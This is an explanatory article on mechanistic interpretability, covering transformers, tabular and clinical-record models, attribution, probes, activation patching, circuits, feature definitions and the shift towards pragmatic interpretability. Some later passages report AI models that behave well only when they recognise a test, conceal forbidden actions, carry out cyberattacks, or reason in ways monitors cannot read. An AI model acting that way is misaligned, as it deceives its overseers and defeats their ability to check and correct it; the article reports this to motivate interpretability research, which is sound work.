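# Mechanistic interpretability and its limits outside language models: sparse features, tabular models and clinical models

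## Neural networks, tables and patient records

Mechanistic interpretability research explains the behaviour of neural networks by studying the computations inside them. It examines the numbers a network produces between input and answer, whereas ordinary testing compares the network's answers with the correct ones. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's roots to the 1980s, when Hinton showed that networks can spread a concept over many units. In 2014, Zeiler and Fergus found that the early layers of an image classifier detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Most recent work concerns language models, but researchers have now applied the same tools to other networks, including models that make predictions from spreadsheets and models trained on the coded events in hospital records.

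### Layers, activations and directions

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on examples with known answers. The designers specify this procedure, but they do not decide what any single weight will stand for.

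A layer's activation for an input is the list of numbers the layer computes for that input. A list of 384 numbers is a vector, or a point in a space of 384 dimensions. A direction in that space is another list of 384 numbers, usually scaled to length one. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives how far the activation extends along the direction. In two dimensions, the activation (2, 1) extends 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). If activations extend far along some direction for patients with damaged hearts but not for other patients, that direction may represent the concept "heart damage", even if no single entry does.

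### The transformer

Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which are networks that process sequences of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps. The model first looks up a starting vector for each token, called an embedding. A series of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer followed by a small ordinary network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes each token's vector separately. Finally, the unembedding step converts the final vector into a score for every possible output.

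Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a short "value" vector for every token and a set of weights that determine how strongly each token draws on each of the others. For each token, the head combines the value vectors according to these weights and adds the result to that token's vector. In a hospital record, for example, a head could bring information about an earlier diagnosis to the position of a later blood test.

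Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token, so at any depth that vector is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Elhage and colleagues also point out that rotating the whole space would not change the model's behaviour if the weights that read from it and write to it were adjusted to match. The individual coordinates therefore have no special status, which is a good reason to look for meaning in directions.

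### A network trained on one table

The simplest of the non-language models is a network that learns to predict one column of a single table. In the invented table below, the last column is the label, and the task is to predict it for the fourth patient. Troponin T is a protein that leaks into the blood from damaged heart muscle.

| Age | Sex | Systolic pressure | Creatinine | Troponin T | Died in hospital |
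|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | M | 131 | 0.9 | 0.01 | no |
| 83 | F | 92 | 2.3 | 0.48 | yes |
| 62 | M | 118 | 1.1 | 0.02 | no |
| 71 | F | 98 | 1.4 | 0.62 | ? |

*Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (2026) describes the usual routine: choose a type of model, fit its weights to the labelled rows, tune its settings and evaluate it on rows held back from training. The trained network takes a single row without the label as input, here (71, F, 98, 1.4, 0.62). The third value is always systolic pressure. What the network has learned about these patients is stored in its weights, which are of no use for a table with different columns.

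Neural networks have struggled with tabular data. Columns come in different units and types, many have missing values, and some are irrelevant. Gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, handled these problems better and dominated the field for about twenty years. *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) still describes tree ensembles as strong baselines that often match or beat the early deep-learning models for tables. Researchers who interpret a network trained on one table are therefore often studying a model that practitioners would have had reason not to use.

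### A model that learns from the rows it is shown

Tabular foundation models changed that position. The best known is TabPFN. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented its second version, which outperformed tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. It took 2.8 seconds on a classification task for which the competing methods had four hours of tuning.

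Pretraining across tables is difficult because the same number can be a blood pressure in one table and a melting point in the next. Language models largely avoid this problem because a word means roughly the same thing in every document. TabPFN addresses it by learning a procedure for making predictions from whatever rows it receives. Hollmann and colleagues generated around 100 million synthetic tables, each from a random network of causes and effects, hid some of the labels and trained a transformer to predict them. After this one-time training, a user can give the model a new table with labelled and unlabelled rows, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights. This is in-context learning, the same mechanism by which a language model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt.

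The input for the fourth patient above is the whole four-row table. TabPFN v2 keeps a separate vector for every cell. According to *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026), a row with five input columns and a label becomes six tokens, with a placeholder for the unknown label, so four rows make 24 vectors. Attention runs among the cells of each row and among the cells of each column, and the model computes its prediction from the placeholder's final vector. Everything specific to these patients is in the activations, whereas in a network trained on one table it would be in the weights.

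Other designs differ in which parts of the table receive a vector. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) explains that cell-by-cell attention requires a lot of computation because, for every column, the amount grows with the square of the number of rows. TabICL embeds the columns first, then compresses each row into a few summary tokens, and then lets the unlabelled rows attend to the labelled ones. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes a similar design, with three blocks for columns, three that condense each row into four summary tokens, and 24 that work on rows as vectors of 512 numbers. TabPFN-3.5 instead alternates column and row steps layer by layer. These choices affect what a researcher studying the model's internals can learn from a single vector. In TabPFN v2, a vector belongs to one cell, such as the fourth patient's troponin, though attention will have mixed other information into it, whereas in the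 last 24 blocks of TabPFN-3 it belongs to a patient, with all the columns already blended.

### A model that reads coded events

A patient-record model takes a history as a sequence, much as a language model takes a sentence. FlatASCEND, which Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *FlatASCEND*, built to generate continuations of such histories, turns each clinical event into one token. A short invented history in its notation:

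`SEX:F` `AGE:D5` `DX:SEPSIS` `LAB:CREATININE:Q3` `LAB:TROPONIN_T:Q5`

These tokens describe a woman in the fifth of ten age bands with a diagnosis of sepsis, a mid-range creatinine and a high troponin. The model's builders sorted each laboratory test's results into five equal groups, or quintiles, so `Q5` means the highest fifth. This discards information, because a troponin just inside the top group and one ten times higher get the same token. The basic vocabulary has only 220 tokens: 150 for laboratory results (30 tests at five levels), 32 for classes of drugs, 22 for diagnoses and 16 for demographic and other markers.

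The model uses the tokens so far to predict the next event and the time until it happens. Because many events share a visit, the time prediction combines a probability that no time passes with a distribution over longer gaps. The network is an ordinary small transformer with eight layers, a 384-dimensional residual stream and 14.5 million parameters, while other patient-record models have billions. The starting vector of a laboratory token is the sum of a vector for the test and a vector for the level. This matters when searching for directions, because "highest fifth" adds the same vector to a troponin token as to a creatinine token before the first layer.

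FlatASCEND was trained on several collections of records, the largest of which was MIMIC-IV, a standard resource in medical machine learning. Version 3.1 covers 364,627 people who came to the emergency department or an intensive care unit of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2008 and 2022 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, *MIMIC-IV*, 2024). It documents 546,028 hospital stays and 94,458 intensive care stays. Researchers must complete training and sign a data use agreement to get access. The curators shifted all of a patient's dates by one random offset to protect identities. This hides the calendar year but keeps the hours between two blood tests correct. They deliberately did not clean the data, so it includes implausible values.

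Two properties of MIMIC-IV affect any model trained on it. First, its diagnosis codes come from billing. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe how trained staff assign the codes after reading the signed notes. A code therefore summarises a stay and may not mark when a doctor recognised the illness. Second, the data come from one hospital. When Sainsbury and colleagues applied their MIMIC-trained model unchanged to records from 208 other hospitals, the quality of its output fell sharply. Diagnoses made up 18.1% of the tokens in those records, against 1.5% in MIMIC-IV.

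### What attribution answers

Attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to a prediction, is the usual way to explain predictions from all three kinds of model. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the most influential attribution method. SHAP takes the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the inputs.

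Suppose the average predicted risk of death is 0.10 and the fourth patient's is 0.40, and consider only age and troponin. Revealing troponin first raises the prediction from 0.10 to 0.30, and age then takes it to 0.40. In the other order, age raises it to 0.14 and troponin adds the remaining 0.26. SHAP averages over the orders. Troponin gets (0.20 + 0.26) / 2 = 0.23, age gets (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07, and the two shares add up to the 0.30 that needed explaining. In general, for a set *F* of inputs, the share of input *i* is

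$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

where *f(S)* is the expected prediction when only the inputs in *S* are known. Lundberg and Lee used a result from game theory to show that no other additive split satisfies three conditions at once: the shares sum to the prediction, absent inputs get nothing, and an input whose contribution grows never loses credit.

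*f(S)* is hard to compute in practice because few models accept a row with missing values. Common implementations fill the gaps with values from other rows, as if the columns were independent. Real columns are correlated, so the filled-in rows can describe patients unlike any in the data. *VRLLM* (2026) notes that this can distort the scores. Barez and colleagues report that different attribution methods can also give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

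Many attribution methods use only a model's predictions. They run unchanged on TabPFN or TabICL, but slowly, because these models do their heavy computation at prediction time. *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, a post in the machine learning newsletter Mindful Modeler, reports that a simple importance score for a table of 1,000 rows took 104 seconds to compute on a laptop. These methods are also limited because they give identical scores to two models with identical predictions, even if the models work differently inside.

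Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, explain that SHAP can show which inputs mattered but not what concepts the model has learned. For example, SHAP could attribute a large share of a prediction to troponin whether the network represents heart damage, represents abnormal blood results of any kind, or has merely associated the test with very sick patients.

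### Measures and probes

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is one of a handful of measures that recur in research on what models represent. It scores yes-or-no predictions and is the probability that a random positive case receives a higher score than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. If a model predicted risks of death of 0.8 and 0.4 for two patients who died, and 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three who survived, it ranked the patient who died higher in five of the six possible pairs, an AUC of 0.83.

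For predictions of quantities, the usual score is R-squared, the share of the variation that the predictions account for. If three hospital stays last 2, 4 and 6 days, their squared distances from the mean sum to 8. Predictions of 3, 4 and 5 days leave squared errors that sum to 2, so R-squared is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The score is negative when the predictions do worse than predicting the mean every time.

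Explained variance applies the same arithmetic to activations. It measures how well they are reproduced by a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds activations from a few learned directions. If the activations' total variation is 100 and the reconstruction misses 15 of it, explained variance is 0.85.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 24 / 25 = 0.96. Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and perpendicular vectors score 0.

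A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read some quantity out of activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so its weights form a direction. If a linear probe predicted blood lactate from FlatASCEND's 384 numbers with an R-squared of 0.8 on patients kept out of the fitting, a single direction in the residual stream would account for four fifths of the variation in lactate among those patients. Simplicity matters because a powerful probe might compute the lactate level from scattered information instead of reading out a value already present in the activations.

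A model may not use information that can be read perfectly from its activations. A patient's sex, for example, may be easy to read because it was among the input tokens, even if the predicted risk of death does not depend on it. To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activations and measure how the output changes.

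## What mechanistic interpretability tries to establish

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make four kinds of claim, which are easy to confuse but each need their own evidence. They may claim that they can read some quantity from a network's activations, that a component responds to a concept, that the component causes the output, or that they know the whole algorithm.

### Four kinds of claim

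A researcher who claims to read a quantity from a network's activations needs a probe that predicts it well on new cases. But the score depends on the probe as well as the network. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, explain that a linear probe detects only what the network stores linearly, while a flexible enough probe can memorise the answers regardless of the network. Their extreme case is a captioning system in which engineers train a language model on top of a frozen image network. The language model formally counts as a probe of the image network, but it has plainly learned the captioning task itself. One safeguard is to fit the same probe to an untrained network. If it scores just as well there, the original score is weak evidence of what the network learned in training.

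The evidence that a particular neuron, attention head or direction responds to a concept is its activity across a wide range of inputs, including those that should not activate it. For example, the patients who activate a neuron most strongly may all have had heart attacks, but the neuron may also respond more weakly to kidney failure, which can raise troponin too.

Neither kind of evidence shows that the component affects the prediction, because only an intervention can support a causal claim. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) divides the field's methods into those that observe a network and those that intervene in it.

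Knowing a network's algorithm means knowing the steps that lead from input to output and which weights carry out each step. Someone who knows this should be able to predict the network's output on new inputs, including its mistakes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes the search for the algorithm as a cycle in which researchers break the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal and revise it.

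The other three claims can all be true while the algorithm remains unknown. Suppose a probe reads troponin from a layer, one neuron in that layer responds to high troponin, and removing the neuron lowers the fourth patient's predicted risk of death from 0.40 to 0.25. One network might add 0.15 to every patient's risk when troponin is high. Another might add more for older patients, with 0.15 added for a 71-year-old. Both would give these three results. The results also don't show how earlier layers compute the neuron's activity or where the remaining 0.25 comes from.

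### Ablation and activation patching

In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure how the output changes. They do this by setting the component's activity to zero or to its average over many inputs. The average is often safer, because later layers may never have received a zero from that component and may behave oddly when they do.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher chooses two inputs that differ in one respect, conventionally called clean and corrupted, and records a measure *m* of the output for each. The model then runs on the corrupted input again, this time with one component's activation replaced by its value from the clean run. The restoration is the share of the original difference that comes back:

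$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

The clean input is the fourth patient, with a troponin of 0.62 and a predicted risk of 0.40. The corrupted input is the same patient with troponin changed to 0.01. If this change lowers the predicted risk to 0.15, and copying one attention head's output from the clean run into the corrupted run raises it to 0.30, the restoration is (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.40 − 0.15) = 0.6. That head's output is enough to recover 60% of troponin's effect on this patient's predicted risk.

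Ablation and patching can give conflicting results for the same component because ablation tests whether it is necessary and patching tests whether it is sufficient, given the state of the rest of the network. Suppose two heads each output 1 when troponin is high and 0 when it is low, and a later layer takes the larger value. Setting one head to 0 in the high-troponin run leaves the result at 1, so the head looks irrelevant. But copying that head's high-troponin output into the low-troponin run raises the result from 0 to 1. If the later layer takes the smaller value instead, ablating either head lowers the result from 1 to 0, but patching either head alone leaves it at 0.

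Patching the complete state of a transformer after a layer cannot show where a computation happens, because it always restores the clean output. Let *h(x)* be that state, meaning the residual stream at every token. All later computation depends on the input only through *h(x)*, so the output is *g(h(x))*, where *g* stands for the remaining layers. Copying the complete clean state into the corrupted run produces *g(h(x_clean))*, which is the clean output. The restoration is therefore exactly 1 at every layer, whether the network is trained or random.

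Patching part of a model's state can be informative. TabPFN v2, for example, computes its prediction from the vector of a placeholder cell, and a researcher could patch that vector alone. If the two inputs differ only in troponin, the placeholder starts out identical in both runs, so patching it at the start restores nothing. Patching it after the last layer must restore everything, because the prediction depends on nothing else. The only finding is where restoration rises between those two points, which shows when information about troponin reaches the placeholder.

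### Features, circuits and universality

Testing a network's components one at a time is not enough to work out the algorithm it uses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed that researchers could work towards that algorithm by studying individual neurons and the weights between them. The essay, based mainly on the image classifier InceptionV1, set out the programme that became mechanistic interpretability.

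"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are their fundamental units and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and compared them to Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

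Their best-supported example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different angle. They generated images that excited a neuron as much as possible, looked through photographs that excited it, and drew artificial curves at many angles. They also rotated photographs until one neuron in the family stopped responding and its neighbour started. They then used the weights to trace how simpler line and curve detectors in earlier layers build each neuron, and found that the later neurons that use its output detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, they set the weights of a curve detector by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

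The tests with images show what the neurons respond to, and the tests on weights recover a small part of the network's algorithm. Olah and colleagues conceded that the neurons might occasionally respond to something else, and that many of the smaller weights had no known role. Few features studied since have been tested in as many ways.

One neuron in the same network was hard to interpret because it responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. Olah and colleagues attributed polysemantic neurons to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature across several neurons.

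The essay's standard of evidence came from natural science. Anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do, and a failed prediction counts against the explanation. The case for universality was weak by that standard, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal, because they had seen only curve detectors and a few other simple features in several image classifiers.

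They thought that research on circuits could continue without universality, though it might have to concentrate on a few important models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* is more pessimistic and describes efforts to understand large language models as practically doomed if every network learns its own procedures. There is less reason to expect networks trained on different tables to learn the same features, because two tables may have no columns in common, while photographs of almost anything contain edges and curves.

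### A network that adds on a circle

The programme's clearest success is the analysis of a small transformer that adds numbers. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained the transformer on addition modulo 113, which keeps the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had one layer, four attention heads, 512 MLP neurons and fewer than 250,000 weights. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

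It soon answered every training pair correctly while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues wanted to know what the network had learned, and found that it places numbers on circles and adds their angles, much as one adds hours on a clock face:

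1. The embedding converts each input *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The angle per unit is *w* = 2π*k*/113, where the whole number *k* is the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the coordinates of the two inputs, using the identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For every candidate answer *c*, the output weights compute cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.
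4. The network adds up these scores over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency alone would leave the correct answer almost tied with a wrong one. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 and the correct answer scores 1, but at frequency 35 the wrong answer scores −0.99. With all five frequencies weighted equally, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the correct answer totals 5.

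The evidence covers every stage of the computation. Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies, to the embedding. Only six of 56 frequencies had appreciable weight, and later parts of the network made significant use of five of those. Ten waves, a sine and a cosine for each of the five, reproduced the map from MLP neurons to outputs with an error below 0.55% of its size. The map also defines ten directions in the MLP's activations, and along each one the predicted sine or cosine of *w*(*a*+*b*) accounted for between 93% and 98% of the variance.

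They also tested the explanation by intervening on the network. Ablating the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while ablating the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved its performance. When they replaced the network's outputs with the formula from step 3, using five fitted coefficients, the error on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the outputs, and the rest appears to be noise that slightly hurts performance.

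Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues explain the sudden jump in accuracy. Throughout training, they measured how well the network performed with only the five frequencies and how badly it performed without them. Both measures changed smoothly long before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the circular algorithm alongside the memorised answers. The jump came when weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised part.

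This result sets a demanding standard for other work, and the task was unusually favourable. Researchers could run the network on every possible input, they knew the correct answer exactly, and mathematicians already knew the identities the network used. FlatASCEND is small compared with a modern language model, but nobody can list all possible patient histories or write down the correct formula for what happens next.

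Success also depended on choosing the right mathematical description. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that Fourier transforms are specific to modular addition. Earlier analyses of networks that multiply modulo a prime had found weight at all frequencies, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this finding to using the wrong set of waves to analyze the networks.

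For any prime modulus, the powers of a single number give every nonzero remainder, so multiplying remainders amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 5. When the multiplication network is described using waves over these exponents, its embedding is sparse and its neurons fall into clean groups by frequency. A network can therefore look incomprehensible because the researcher is describing it in the wrong terms, and for a model of blood tests nobody knows the right terms in advance.

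### When several explanations fit

Other networks learn modular addition differently. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that Zhong and colleagues called the circular algorithm the "clock", found an alternative they named the "pizza", and showed that one model can run several algorithms in parallel. A researcher who found only the clock in such a model would have a correct but incomplete explanation.

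Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux and colleagues applied this idea to explanations of networks and found that an explanation can fail to be unique in four ways. Several circuits in one network can each reproduce its behaviour with no error. A single circuit can have several valid interpretations. Several algorithms can match the same network perfectly under causal tests, and one algorithm can match several subspaces of the network's activations.

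The logical function "exactly one of A and B is true" can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two methods have different intermediate steps but give the same answer for all four combinations of true and false, so testing only the final answer cannot distinguish them.

Causal abstraction is meant to settle such cases by testing the intermediate steps. The researcher proposes an algorithm, maps each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable. Suppose a network adds three numbers and the proposed algorithm first computes *s*, the sum of the first two. For the input (1, 2, 3), *s* is 3, and for (4, 5, 6) it is 9. The researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the state of the part mapped to *s* with its state from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the proposal is right,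 the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted result. Méloux and colleagues found that several incompatible algorithms could each score a perfect 1.

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also matched algorithms with perfect accuracy to language models that had random weights and could not do the task. An unrestricted mapping can recover the input from a layer's state, compute the algorithm's variable from it, and translate any change to that variable into a state that yields the required output. The mapping then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Overly flexible probes have the same problem,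 and interventions do not remove it.

Researchers usually respond by allowing only simple mappings, most often linear ones. This makes an accidental match much less likely, but the conclusion then depends on the assumption that networks store their variables linearly, which may be false for some networks.

A better defence is to take the mapping from the network itself. In the modular-addition network, Nanda and colleagues took the ten directions from the weights that produce the output, and then found the predicted sines and cosines along them. The theory could easily have failed this test, because they had not searched the activations for directions that fitted it.

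Méloux and colleagues also discuss a framework that requires an explanation to pass several complementary tests. Combining evidence from behaviour, interventions, weights and predictions about edited networks rules out many explanations that a single test would admit, but more than one may remain. Any of these is enough to predict how a model will behave after an edit, provided its predictions are right, but we need to know which explanation is true to tell whether the model reasons as a cardiologist would.

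### What the field should aim for

Mechanistic interpretability originally aimed for a complete account of a model's computations. Elhage and colleagues, quoted in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), described recovering a transformer's detailed computations much as a programmer turns a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers could then explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate new ones. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka still define the field as translating networks into human-understandable algorithms, but observe that most research addresses only fragments of that goal. Barez and colleagues distinguish this "ambitious" orientation from a "pragmatic" one, which judges research by its results on safety-related tasks.

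Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved to the pragmatic position over the preceding year. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including their own, and that near-complete reverse engineering still seemed far out of reach. Sparse autoencoders left reconstruction errors that showed no sign of disappearing. When a component is removed, others compensate, as in the example of the two heads above, so ablation is hard to interpret. The behaviour of most interest now also involves long chains of reasoning and outside tools, which add a great deal of complexity.

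The team now starts from a concrete problem and tries the simplest method first. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that showed no misaligned behaviour on existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the model's computation.

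The DeepMind researchers describe ambitious work as one bet among several and want to judge it by its practical results. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, put Nanda's view more starkly, saying that the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead.

Some outsiders had never believed in interpretability. One commenter on the DeepMind post, who had co-written *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, said they had deliberately left interpretability out of that research agenda and that the outcome was entirely foreseeable. They blamed a culture that deferred too much to a few admired figures. Another commenter objected to the new direction, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, and that researchers who must show a payoff within ten years will miss such discoveries. A third replied that the vast majority of progress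 comes from incremental work.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, objects that a team can improve its score on a task without understanding the model any better. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this danger and note that a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They propose to keep checking whether the task still tracks the real goal, and they accept that the task can itself be a prediction that follows from a proposed explanation. On that reading, the modular-addition study would qualify, and the disagreement is mostly about which networks deserve such effort.

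In November 2026, testingthewaters discussed results from the interpretability company Goodfire, which argues that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%, and most neurons appeared to have a single role. testingthewaters asked which texts Goodfire had used and proposed trying unfamiliar patterns, gibberish and malicious prompts. testingthewaters considers an explanation worth having if it predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would.

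Anthropic's interpretability team, which had focused mainly on the ambitious programme, announced its own change of priorities on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team is also pursuing new ways to describe what models do at different levels of abstraction.

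Lindsey's reasons concern urgency more than the objections of Méloux or Sutter. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems this way much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions, and investigators need to establish what led to these actions.

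## Features, superposition and monosemanticity

Researchers have to decide which parts of a network to explain, whether they want a complete account of it or only a useful tool. Most now choose features, but they disagree about what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several uses of the word, including a single neuron, a direction in activation space and a node in a circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that it can also mean a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. A "Golden Gate Bridge feature" may therefore mean the bridge's presence in the text or the network's internal representation of it.

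### Directions, concepts and units of computation

Research on sparse autoencoders usually treats a feature as a direction in activation space that may carry one concept. This is convenient because a researcher can measure how far an activation extends along a direction, and can add or subtract that direction. But some concepts need more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, so it takes two directions to locate a day. If Monday is at angle zero, Tuesday and Sunday are each about 51 degrees away, and both extend 0.62 of the radius along Monday's direction, so that direction can't distinguish them. Any other single direction also flattens the circle and brings some distant days close together.

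A feature can also mean a concept that people recognise. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) objected that this definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have not. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. Counting any function of the input as a feature is too broad, because "cat plus car" would then qualify as much as "cat" does. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

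Their definition is close to a third sense, in which a feature is a unit the model computes with. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity both predict a concept and affect the behaviour associated with it. An experiment with months of the year shows why this is hard to establish. Engels and colleagues asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which month comes four months after January. They then changed the starting month's position on the circle representing the months and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation, and they concluded the circle was the fundamental unit of computation for the task.

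Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that the closely related Llama-3.1-8B does the sum differently. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 in base 10, gets 14, and converts 14 to February. When they copied the part of the activation that held the result into a plain addition prompt, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never answered with a month. They traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer, which also do the addition for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The circle passes a causal test, since changing it changes the answer. But unlike the small modular-addition network, the model does not find the answer by moving around the circle.

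### One meaning or several

A neuron or direction is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Barez and colleagues also require that changing a polysemantic neuron's activity affect the model's behaviour on each of those concepts. Under both definitions, the classification depends on what counts as one concept. A neuron that responds to both heart attacks and kidney failure looks polysemantic if each diagnosis is a separate concept, but may look monosemantic if the concept is raised troponin, which both conditions can cause.

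Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, treat monosemanticity as a matter of degree. For each of four parts of speech, they listed the 80 neurons in the language model Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activity. About 38% of the listed neurons were on all four lists. For a sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 entries, the share was 18%. A shared neuron may still respond to nouns and verbs at clearly different strengths, so they also scored, from 0 to 1, how well each neuron's activity separates the categories. The average score was 0.34 for the model's neurons and 0.54 for the autoencoder's entries. Parts of speech are a harsh test, because an entry that responds to medical vocabulary has one clear meaning but is active on nouns, verbs and adjectives alike.

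### The linear representation hypothesis

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept *i* by a direction φᵢ, and its activation *h(x)* for an input *x* is approximately a weighted sum of these directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

The weight αᵢ(*x*) is the strength of concept *i* in the input *x*. It can be a complicated function of *x*, because the hypothesis only requires the step from concepts to activations to be linear. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, from a weak version, which covers only some.

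Elhage and colleagues argue that linear coding suits the way networks compute. Most of the computation is weighted sums, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a linearly stored concept in one step, whereas other formats would take several layers to decode. They also cite a result on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The success of linear probes and steering supports the weak version of the hypothesis, but cannot show that every concept is stored linearly.

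### Three features in two dimensions

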